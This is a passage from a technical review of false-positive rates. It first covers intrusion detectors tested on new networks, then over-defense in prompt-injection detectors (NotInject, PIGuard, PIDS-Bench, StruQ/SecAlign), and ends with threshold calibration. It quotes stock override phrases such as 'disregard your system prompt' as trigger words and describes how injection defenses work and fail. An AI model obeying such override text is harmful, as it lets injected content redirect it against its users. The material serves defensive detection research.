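| Decision tree | 57% | 56% | 98% | 99% |
| Fully connected network | 58% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 46% | 39% | 73% | 98% |
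| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 61% | 34% | 67% | 99% |

On Gotham, the models missed more attacks and raised far more false alarms. The decision tree was hardly better than guessing. On WUSTL, the tree caught almost every attack only because it flagged almost everything, and all four models were more likely to flag a benign record than an attack.

Hakim and colleagues found that the choice of test set changed which network looked harder. The decision tree's F1 was higher on WUSTL than on Gotham in what they call balanced tests (0.53 and 0.17), but lower with the original proportions of attacks (0.13 and 0.18). The published figures imply that the "balanced" sets were about 37% attacks for WUSTL and 10% for Gotham. With the original proportions, WUSTL's share fell to 7%, while Gotham's was almost the same. The tree's FPR was about 99% on WUSTL and 56% or 57% on Gotham in both tests, so the order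 of the two networks reversed in F1 but not in FPR.

They examined the features to find the cause. To stop the models memorising port numbers, they had replaced each number with one of four broad categories, including "none" for records without a port. The models relied on these categories instead. The tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attacks in Edge-IIoTset but 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

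These percentages describe only attacks, so they could help explain the missed attacks but not the false alarms. To explain the false alarms, Hakim and colleagues would need to compare benign traffic in the same way. Unfamiliar benign traffic is a plausible cause, because the training data contained almost no UDP, a protocol that many networks use for everyday tasks such as looking up web addresses.

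### UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on TON_IoT, then did the reverse. It reports precision and detection rates, which readers can use to estimate the false-positive rate.

| Training data and model | Same dataset: attacks detected | Same dataset: FPR | Other dataset: attacks detected | Other dataset: FPR |
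|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 96% | 7% | 38% | 62% |
| UNSW-NB15, logistic regression | 97% | 24% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| UNSW-NB15, naive Bayes | 83% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| TON_IoT, random forest | 99.9% | 0.6% | 53% | 84% |
| TON_IoT, logistic regression | 99.8% | about 50% | 46% | 76% |
| TON_IoT, naive Bayes | 99.9% | about 95% | 3% | 4% |

Logistic regression trained on UNSW-NB15 scores slightly worse on TON_IoT than a detector that flags every record. Its accuracy is 77.8% and its F1 is 87.5%, which Hossain and colleagues call the best result for transfer in that direction. About 77.9% of the TON_IoT records are attacks, so flagging everything would give an accuracy of about 77.9% and an F1 of about 87.6%.

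The random forest was the best model when tested on the dataset it was trained on. When trained on either dataset and tested on the other, however, it flagged a larger share of benign records than of attacks, so reversing its decisions would have worked better. Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each feature as independent, had a lower FPR on the new dataset than on the old one, but it also missed almost all attacks.

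### A higher F1 with more false alarms

Liu and Patras trained detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains traffic from a simulated organization with 450 ordinary machines. They tested the detectors on CIC-IDS-2017, whose benign traffic is based on the behaviour of 25 users. Both datasets come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, so this change may be easier for detectors to handle than a move between unrelated networks.

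The detectors learned from artificially uniform attacks. In the web-based denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a server with requests, the server always sent back the same content, so a model could learn to recognize these attacks by the size of the reply. Liu and Patras varied the training attacks using 2,000 generated flows with requests and replies of random sizes.

The table gives results on CIC-IDS-2017 before and after this change. The FPRs are estimates based on the published precision and detection rates and an attack share of 20%.

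| Model | F1 | Attacks detected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.44 → 0.69 | 37% → 86% | 8% → 15% |
| CNN-Bi-LSTM, a neural network | 0.53 → 0.90 | 38% → 97% | 1.3% → 4.3% |
| Bi-LSTM, a neural network | 0.53 → 0.91 | 42% → 98% | 4.0% → 4.1% |
| Bi-ALSTM, the NetSentry model | 0.93 → 0.95 | 94% → 98% | 2.3% → 2.2% |

The more varied attacks greatly improved detection, but they didn't reduce false alarms much for any of these models. The decision tree's FPR nearly doubled and CNN-Bi-LSTM's more than tripled, although their F1 rose sharply. A model that can no longer rely on one reply size may have to classify a broader range of traffic as attacks, including some harmless traffic.

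Without the extra training examples, NetSentry's F1 fell only from 0.999 on the original dataset to 0.93 on the new one, but its FPR rose from about 0.01% to 2.3%. That is more than a hundred times as many false alarms for the same amount of benign traffic.

### Other causes of a fall in performance

A detector can do worse on a second dataset because it has fewer features to work with, not only because the network changed. Researchers often have to discard features that the two datasets don't share. Hossain and colleagues used every available feature when they trained and tested on the same dataset, but only seven when they changed datasets: duration, protocol, service, and the bytes and packets sent in each direction. They didn't test the seven-feature models on the datasets used to train them, so some of the drop may come from the missing features.

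They also converted protocol and service names into numbers, without saying whether they used the same numbers for both datasets. If they numbered each dataset separately, the same number could have meant one protocol in training and another in testing.

Hakim and colleagues avoided the first problem by using the same 16 features in every test. Accuracy on Edge-IIoTset was 97.2% with those features, compared with 99.54% in an earlier study that used the full feature set, so the smaller set alone can't explain an FPR of 34% or more on Gotham.

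The WUSTL result is less clear. Four of the 16 features record TCP flags, which mark events such as the start and end of a connection. WUSTL lacks these flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled in zeros. WUSTL also records whole flows, while the training data recorded individual packets. These differences may partly explain the models' FPR of 98% or 99%, and Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect of the missing flags.

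Wrong labels can also distort the result. Liu and Patras found a fault in CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the published flow records for both of their datasets. The program treated the first packet with a closing flag as the end of a connection, although closing a TCP connection takes several packets. The leftover packets could become separate flows, sometimes with the wrong direction and label.

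Liu and Patras confirmed that this had happened with one kind of denial-of-service attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Such flows can make a detector's FPR look too high, as can the jailbreaks hidden among WildChat's benign prompts. They corrected the program and extracted the flows again. They also found that the dataset's recordings of two other attacks contained only packets that open or reset connections, so they replaced one with their own recording and left out the other.

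Detectors can also use ports as shortcuts. Hakim and colleagues cite Gints Engelen and colleagues (2021), who reached high accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017 using only the destination port. Removing ports doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hakim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Muhammad Ahmad Bilal and colleagues, in which models that didn't use addresses or ports still lost up to 30 points of F1 on a new industrial dataset.

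Finally, much of the benign traffic in these datasets is synthetic. Like the DARPA recordings, it may lack much of the variety of real traffic. Two simulations may also differ in ways that two real networks would not. The FPRs above are therefore good evidence that the detectors depended on the details of their training data, but poor predictors of the FPR at any particular company.

### A comparison without a transfer

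*From Detection to Response* (Islam and Saha, 2026) uses "cross-dataset generalization" in a quite different sense, for a detector that classifies flows as benign or as one of two kinds of denial-of-service attack. A language model then uses retrieved security documents to write advice for the analyst. The detector's accuracy was 99.84% on CICIDS2018 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15, which Islam and Saha present as evidence of "strong generalization capability".

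But they trained separate networks for each dataset. The networks for CICIDS2018 had three hidden layers, those for UNSW-NB15 had four, and the two groups used different methods to handle rare attacks. Both results therefore come from detectors tested on the same dataset they were trained on. They show that similar designs can learn either dataset, but not how a detector trained on one would perform on the other.

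Islam and Saha gave both datasets 66 input columns by adding columns of zeros to UNSW-NB15. This makes the inputs the same size, but it doesn't make the columns mean the same thing. A true transfer test would require matching features and running the CICIDS2018 detector on UNSW-NB15 without retraining it.

Islam and Saha report a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.06% because they divide 150 false alarms by all 250,050 test flows. Only 116,248 of those flows were benign, so the FPR was about 0.13%. On UNSW-NB15 it was about 0.6%, but that was for a different detector, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of moving to a new network.

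### What local data can recover

An operator with benign traffic from the new network can reset the threshold without retraining the detector. Liu and Patras did this on CIC-IDS-2017 with the models they had trained on more varied attacks. At an FPR of 1.5%, NetSentry missed 2.6% of attacks and Bi-LSTM missed 10.2%. NetSentry's detection rate therefore fell little, but an FPR of 1.5% is still high for this dataset. It would produce about 31,000 false alarms in five working days, from traffic based on the behaviour of only 25 users.

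Hakim and colleagues tested retraining with labelled records from Gotham. They set aside half of the data for evaluation and used up to a quarter of the other half for training. With 14,805 Gotham records, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The LSTM reached 0.59 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.43 with 14,805. The fully connected network improved only slightly, and the convolutional network didn't improve.

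They report only F1 for this experiment, but F1 and the share of attacks b set an upper limit on the FPR:

FPR ≤ 2 × (1/F1 − 1) × b/(1 − b).

The FPR reaches this limit if the detector catches every attack, because all its errors are then false alarms. With attacks making up about 10% of the evaluation data, retraining cut the tree's FPR from about 57% to no more than 13%. The LSTM's FPR fell from about 31% to no more than 16% at its best. These are large improvements, though the true rates could still be too high for practical use.

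The new Gotham records included attacks as well as benign traffic, so the experiment can't show how much benign records alone would have helped. Hakim and colleagues retrained the tree on all its original data plus the Gotham records, but gave the neural networks only the Gotham records. They didn't train a new tree on the Gotham records alone, and they acknowledge that a substantial part of the tree's recovery may come from this difference in method.

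## Benign text that a prompt-injection detector mistakes for an attack

Prompt-injection detectors often mistake ordinary words for an attack, much as intrusion detectors can mistake an unfamiliar network's ordinary traffic for one. For example, a programmer might ask whether to ignore a compiler warning, and the word "ignore" also appears in many injections. This request is a hard benign example, a harmless input that shares words or form with attacks. Over-defense is a detector's tendency to flag such inputs.

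### How a detector learns to flag a word

Suppose a builder trains a detector on 10,000 attacks and 10,000 benign prompts. The word "ignore" appears in 2,000 of the attacks, many of which tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, but in only 10 of the benign prompts, so it is 200 times as common in attacks. If the detector treats each word as separate evidence, and "ignore" is the only informative word in a prompt, the detector will assign that prompt a 99.5% probability of being an attack.

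A rule that flags every prompt containing "ignore" catches 20% of the attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, so training is likely to favor it. But if 3% of the harmless requests to a coding assistant contain "ignore", the rule alone gives the detector an FPR of at least 3% there. As with the JSON shortcut, a random test split wouldn't reveal this problem.

The builder could add 1,990 benign prompts that contain "ignore". The word would then appear in as many benign prompts as attacks, and the algorithm would have to rely on the rest of the sentence. This works only for words the builder knows are a problem.

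### NotInject

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure over-defense. They ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and benign prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove candidates that seemed unrelated to attacks. Three people with security expertise rated the remaining words from 1 to 5 for how often they appear in attacks, and Li and Liu kept those with an average rating above 3.

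GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences using the resulting 113 trigger words. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three. The model checked the sentences for possible injections, and Li and Liu reviewed them by hand.

NotInject contains only benign prompts, so the FPR is 100% minus the reported accuracy. The table also gives average results on two other sets of benign prompts and two sets of attacks.

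| Detector | FPR on NotInject | FPR on other benign prompts | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge each prompt | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
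| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that flags nothing scores 100% on it, and one that flags a random 1% of inputs scores 99%. Li and Liu's description of an accuracy below 60% as close to random guessing is therefore misleading. Llama Guard 3 has the best score on NotInject partly because it flags few inputs of any kind, including attacks.

PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flag most benign prompts with or without trigger words, so over-defense explains only some of their false positives. The effect of trigger words is easier to see in ProtectAI-v2, which flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. The three-word sentences also include more technical questions, which may account for some of the increase.

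*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested small language models as detectors on 330 of the NotInject prompts and a sample of 5,000 injected emails. In one version, a single model decides whether the prompt is an attack. In the "court" version, one model argues that the prompt is harmless, another argues that it is an attack, and a third decides.

| Model | Method | FPR on NotInject | Injected emails detected |
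|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Single judge | 41.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Court | 26.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 8 billion parameters | Single judge | 9.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 8 billion parameters | Court | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | Single judge | 0.9% | 17.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Court | 0.9% | 25.6% |

With Gemma and Llama, the court reduced false alarms but missed many more attacks. It improved detection without raising the FPR only with Phi, and even then it missed about three-quarters of the attacks. A judge that rarely flags anything can therefore easily achieve a low FPR on NotInject.

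### Training with generated benign sentences

Li and Liu trained InjecGuard with a method called Mitigating Over-defense for Free. They trained an initial detector and tested it on every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token should count as an attack, so any token the detector flagged showed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of the flagged tokens. They kept sentences that passed a safety check, added them to the training data, and trained a new detector from scratch.

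Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, and renamed the detector PIGuard. *PIGuard* reports a relative gain of 30.4% in average accuracy over the best existing model. In the 2024 version, the relative gain was 30.8%, with average accuracy of 83.5% for the detector and 63.8% for ProtectAI-v2.

Experiments from the 2024 version show what each part of the training contributed:

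| Training data | FPR on NotInject | FPR on other benign prompts | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Basic data and 435 attacks in formats such as CSV and HTML | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| The same, with 500 generated benign sentences | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| The same, with 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| The same, with 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

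Adding 435 attacks to the training data raised the false-positive rate on NotInject by 11 percentage points but lowered it on the other benign prompts.

With 1,000 generated sentences, the detector made fewer false alarms and caught slightly more attacks than it did without them. Changing the threshold alone couldn't do both. Li and Liu also tried an existing method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, which gave a similar FPR on NotInject (13.3%) but detected only 65.5% of attacks. Doubling the number of sentences in their own method to 2,000 reduced detection to 71.1%. They chose 1,000 by comparing results on the test sets, so the final figures are somewhat optimistic.

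The large gain on NotInject is also partly due to the test's similarity to the training data, because Li and Liu used the same model and instructions to write the NotInject sentences and the extra training sentences. On a separate collection of hard benign examples from Lakera's PINT benchmark, the method reduced the FPR only from 12.1% to 8.9%, which is still far too high for most uses. This smaller reduction is probably a better guide to the method's effect on unfamiliar text.

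### Models trained to resist injections

A developer can also build the defense into the language model. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow its intended instructions and ignore injected ones. The model doesn't produce a separate attack score, so the share of harmless requests it fails to answer takes the place of the FPR.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether these models reject harmless text because of its position, its words or its topic. To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model gave no recognisable answer to each. These are the results for questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge:

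| Model and defense | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama figures are hard to interpret because the prompt put the second question in a separate input field. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the field for outside data, so these models may have been behaving as intended. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same instruction, so those results are much better evidence of a position shortcut.

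Li and colleagues also gave Mistral prompts with five questions each. The version trained with StruQ answered every first question but only 61%, 60%, 56% and 55% of the second through fifth. The original model answered at least 98% at every position. Most of the drop came between the first and second questions, so the main effect of the training was that the model answered fewer questions after the first.

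For trigger words, they tested separate detectors on the 113 three-word sentences from NotInject, then removed the trigger words and tested them again.

| Detector | FPR with trigger words | FPR without them |
|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |

Retesting the NotInject sentences without their trigger words is more convincing than comparing NotInject with a different set of benign prompts, because most of each sentence stays the same. The trigger words explain most of the false alarms from ProtectAI-v2 and PromptGuard 2, but few of those from Lakera Guard and almost none from Deepset. Removing words can leave an odd sentence, which may itself affect the score. Lakera Guard's result differs greatly from the 20.4% that Li and Liu found on the same 113 sentences.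 It is a commercial service, so its model or settings may have changed between the two tests.

Trigger words had a smaller effect on the models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. When Li and colleagues asked them to classify the three-word sentences, these models wrongly flagged between 0% and 15.9%, compared with 7.1% for the original Llama-3 and 2.7% for the original Mistral.

The evidence for a topic shortcut is weak. Llama-3's average accuracy on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% after StruQ training, and Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 10.1% after SecAlign training. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to topics missing from the defense training. But five of the six averages they report match those from their two-question experiment, so much of the drop may come from position. They also didn't measure accuracy on familiar topics for comparison.

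### PIDS-Bench

NotInject is small, and a language model wrote its sentences. Shire and Kim built a larger benchmark that includes prompts from public collections. Its main dataset has 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them attacks. They used 27,093 for training and split the rest between validation and testing.

Shire and Kim trained each of three detectors five times, with different random seeds, and averaged the results. One detector applies logistic regression to weighted counts of words and word pairs. The other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text.

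Shire and Kim's hard benign set contains 1,472 prompts. They took 872 from three public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly, selecting prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour without considering whether any detector flagged them. The other 600 were written for the set and fall into eight categories, including security lessons, analyses of attacks and harmless role-play.

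The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5:

| Measure | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on held-out data | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| FPR on held-out data | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| FPR on security-related public prompts | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| FPR on written hard cases | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa's false-positive rate was about 25 times as high on the public prompts as on the held-out data. Sampling error can't account for this gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the rate on the public prompts is 28.8% to 34.2%. Bad labels can't account for it either. In a sample of 200 hard benign prompts, one annotator confirmed 197 as benign, and a second, who couldn't see the labels, disagreed about only one of the 200.

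Word associations are easiest to see in the word-count detector. The words that raised its scores most included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". A question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky scored 0.717, and a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.850.

Shire and Kim also tested a list of handwritten keyword patterns. On the held-out data, it caught 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, but it flagged 22.9% of the hard benign prompts. So a few alarming phrases can be more common in harmless discussions of security than in attacks.

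DeBERTa also flagged harmless prompts more often when they assigned a role, such as "act as a teacher", or told the model to run something. It flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with this kind of grammatical structure and 24.7% of the others. The difference remained within a single group of LMSYS prompts, at 62.7% and 38.3%, so it can't be due only to differences between collections.

DeBERTa's FPR also varied by collection, from 37.0% on LMSYS to 18.3% on OpenAssistant and 4.7% on Dolly. The training data included rewritten prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. Shire and Kim didn't test this directly by retraining the detectors without OpenAssistant or Dolly.

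Detectors from other developers gave quite different results at their default thresholds:

| Detector | FPR on public prompts | FPR on written cases | Attacks detected in held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 85.8% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% | 94.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 23.7% | 9.7% | 42.0% |

ProtectAI-v2 did much better on the public prompts than on the written ones, while Llama Guard 3 did the reverse. A builder who tested on only one set could choose the wrong detector for the other. Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes more over-defense than general safety training does. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 also detect far fewer attacks.

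### Medical, legal, financial and code examples

Another part of PIDS-Bench tests detectors on specialised text in four domains. Each domain has 250 benign examples from a public collection and 250 attacks that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the domain's vocabulary.

| Domain | DistilBERT: FPR | DistilBERT: attacks detected | Word counts: FPR | Word counts: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0% | 98.8% |
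| Legal | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

Both detectors did well on medical and financial text, so unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't always cause false alarms. On legal text, they caught almost every attack but flagged a quarter of the benign examples. On code, DistilBERT raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the attacks. Its F1 of 0.889 across all four domains doesn't reflect either problem.

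DistilBERT's FPR on legal text had a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points across training runs. Two detectors trained on the same data could therefore flag very different shares of benign legal text, even if they performed equally well on the held-out data. The legal examples come from the European Court of Human Rights, so the FPR on contracts or clients' emails could be much higher or lower.

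Shire and Kim also changed the format of 333 hard benign prompts. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them in JSON, 79.6% with surrounding text added, and 91.8% with an added opening that resembled a system prompt. It flagged 38.3% of the full hard benign set in its original form. Format can therefore make over-defense much worse, but because these prompts were already difficult, the results don't show how DeBERTa would treat an ordinary question in JSON.

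### Why a different threshold doesn't solve the problem

Raising the threshold to remove false alarms works only if enough attacks score higher than the benign prompts. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32.1% of the hard benign prompts at 0.9 or higher and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower. Few scored near the 0.5 threshold, so a small adjustment would make little difference.

Shire and Kim searched thresholds from 0 to 1 for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the held-out data and an FPR of at most 10% on the public prompts. No threshold met both targets for any of the three detectors in any training run. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-count detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

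An F1 of 0.95 requires a detector to catch at least 90.5% of attacks, even if it raises no false alarms. If users accept more missed attacks, DistilBERT can bring its FPR on the full hard benign set below 5%, but it then caught 78.9% of the attacks in the held-out data. The published figures for DeBERTa conflict. Shire and Kim report that its lowest FPR on that set was 15.5% with a detection rate of at least 50%, but they also write that it met the 10% target with a detection rate of up to 92.2%.

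They also tested temperature scaling, which makes a detector's scores more accurate as probabilities. If the detector calculates a number z for an input, its original score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Temperature scaling divides z by a positive constant T before this calculation. Shire and Kim chose T on the validation data, and its average for DeBERTa was 2.02. At that value, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91, 0.90 becomes about 0.75, and 0.50 stays the same.

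The detector therefore flags the same inputs at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign. Scaling also keeps the scores in the same order, so flagging everything above 0.90 before scaling has the same effect as flagging everything above about 0.75 afterwards, and the ROC curve doesn't change. The average gap between DeBERTa's scores and the actual proportions of attacks fell from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but its FPR on the hard benign set remained 38.25%.

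Any other adjustment that preserves the order of the scores has the same limit. It could push a harmless security question below the threshold, but every attack that scored lower than the question would fall below it too. The detector can only do better by ranking the inputs differently, which requires new information or new training.

### Adding hard benign examples to the training data

Shire and Kim next added 419 written hard benign examples to the training data and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT. None of the new examples appeared in the test sets.

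| Test | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR on written hard cases | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR on public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on held-out data | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1 on the four specialised domains | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

The extra examples almost eliminated false alarms on the written cases but had little or no effect on the public prompts. DistilBERT's FPR on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but the change varied too much between the five runs to be statistically significant. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 made no clear difference to the FPR on the public prompts.

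The detectors may have learned to recognise the style of the written examples. Because all 419 were benign, the detectors could have used that style as another source shortcut, treating text written in it as harmless. They might then miss an attack in the same style. Shire and Kim didn't test this, though adding a copy of each new example with an attack inserted would make the shortcut much less useful.

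They also didn't try adding security-related prompts from the public collections, so their result doesn't prove that hard benign training fails in general. Fomin's FPR on Enron emails was much lower when the training data included other Enron emails, which suggests that examples from the right source could help considerably. A builder with access to a service's real prompts could test this by training on some and evaluating on others.

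### From hard test sets to ordinary traffic

The FPR of 31.4% applies to prompts that Shire and Kim selected because they were about difficult subjects. If such prompts make up a share h of a service's benign traffic, and DeBERTa treats the rest like the held-out data, its overall FPR is

(1 − h) × 1.2% + h × 31.4%.

This gives about 1.5% when h is 1%, 4.3% when h is 10% and 16% when h is 50%. Over-defense may therefore be a minor problem for a recipe assistant but a serious one for a service that helps security staff.

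The estimate assumes that the 1.2% figure holds for ordinary prompts, which is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini rewrote every benign prompt in the main data, including the test split. About half of the attacks came from public datasets, so text in a person's own words may have appeared in training mostly as attacks. A detector could then flag real users' prompts partly for their writing style, whatever the subject.

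This can't explain all of the false alarms. The medical and financial collections weren't part of the rewritten training data, yet DistilBERT and the word-count detector flagged almost none of their benign examples. But Shire and Kim don't report an FPR for ordinary LMSYS prompts on other subjects, so we can't tell how much of the 37.0% FPR on LMSYS comes from security-related content and how much from differences between real prompts and rewritten ones.

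The same uncertainty affects their precision figures, which use the low FPR from the held-out data:

| Share of traffic that is benign | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99% | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 99.9% | 0.070 | 0.038 |

At a precision of 0.070, DeBERTa raises about 13 false alarms for each real attack it catches. If 10% of the benign traffic resembled the public security prompts, its false-positive rate would be 4.3%, and it would raise about 43 false alarms for each real attack it catches.

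## Setting a threshold and estimating its false-positive rate on new traffic

An operator can make the false-positive rate much easier to predict by collecting a few thousand benign inputs from the traffic the detector will receive, setting a threshold on some of them, and checking it on the rest. This doesn't change how the detector ranks attacks relative to benign inputs, so it can't help where no threshold is acceptable, as Shire and Kim found with their three detectors.

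### The basic procedure

1. Collect n benign examples from the traffic the detector will receive, leaving out any that its builders used for training.
2. Run the detector on them and rank their scores from highest to lowest.
3. Choose a number k in advance and use the k-th highest score as the threshold.
4. Flag every new input that scores above the threshold.

The expected FPR is then at most k/(n + 1). With 999 examples and k = 10, it is 1%.

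If a new benign input and the n old ones all come from the same traffic, the new input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The detector flags the new input only if its score ranks among the top k, which has probability k/(n + 1). Ties can only lower this probability, because the detector doesn't flag an input whose score equals the threshold.

The argument works for any detector, even an inaccurate one. It assumes only that the old and new benign inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution meet this condition. A sample from January may not be exchangeable with traffic from June, and a sample of chat messages isn't exchangeable with emails.

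The calibration sample must also have the same mix of easy and hard benign examples as the traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that precision changed threefold with the share of hard benign examples in the test. An operator who fills the calibration sample with hard benign examples will set the threshold too high for ordinary traffic and miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch.

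### Limiting the chance of a bad threshold

The figure k/(n + 1) is the average FPR across many operators who each collect their own sample. If the scores have no ties, one operator's FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With n = 999 and k = 10, the FPR has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. It has a 46% chance of exceeding 1% and about a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

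The goal of Neyman-Pearson classification is to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping the FPR below a fixed limit, α. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) credits Cannon and colleagues (2002) and Scott and Nowak (2005) with first formulating the problem for distributions known only through samples. The early method chose the rule that missed the fewest attacks in the sample while keeping the sample's FPR close to α or below it. It guaranteed that the true FPR would exceed α by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. This guarantee is too loose for rare attacks, because 1/√n is still one percentage point with 10,000 examples.

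Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a tighter method that works with any detector that produces scores. It uses the same ranking as the basic procedure but chooses k more cautiously. If the threshold is the k-th highest benign score, then

P(FPR > α) ≤ Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

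The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than k false alarms from n benign inputs when the FPR is exactly α. The operator picks the largest k that keeps this chance below a tolerance δ. With n = 999, α = 1% and δ = 5%, k is 5. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, and the average FPR is 0.5%.

The extra confidence means detecting fewer attacks. In the original domain of the earlier Gaussian example, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.5% reduces the detection rate from 75% to 66%.

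Tong and colleagues also simulated the more common practice of choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the sample's FPR within the limit. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 benign examples, and set the limit at 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. Their method met the limit at least 95% of the time.

Even the highest benign score may be too low a threshold if the sample is small. The method needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 benign examples for an FPR limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *PVDetector* (2026), which tests injection detectors on single-purpose agents, set thresholds for an FPR of at most 1% using only 100 benign queries. With so few, even a threshold at the highest score leaves a 37% chance that the true FPR is above 1%. The paper's later tests on other queries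 could reveal such an error.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) shows how the choice of target FPR affects stability. It tested a detector for injections that contain a trigger and a condition, using ten different splits of the attack components. With thresholds set on benign data for an FPR of 5%, the measured FPR was 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the detector caught 88.0% of unseen attacks. With thresholds set to allow no false alarms, the average detection rate was 35%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. A zero-alarm threshold depends on the single highest benign score, which can vary greatly between samples.

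### Conformal outlier tests

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat the same calculation as a statistical test. If higher scores are more suspicious, a new input with score s has the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

Flagging inputs with p ≤ k/(n + 1) raises exactly the same alarms as setting the threshold at the k-th highest score, but p-values make two further problems easier to handle.

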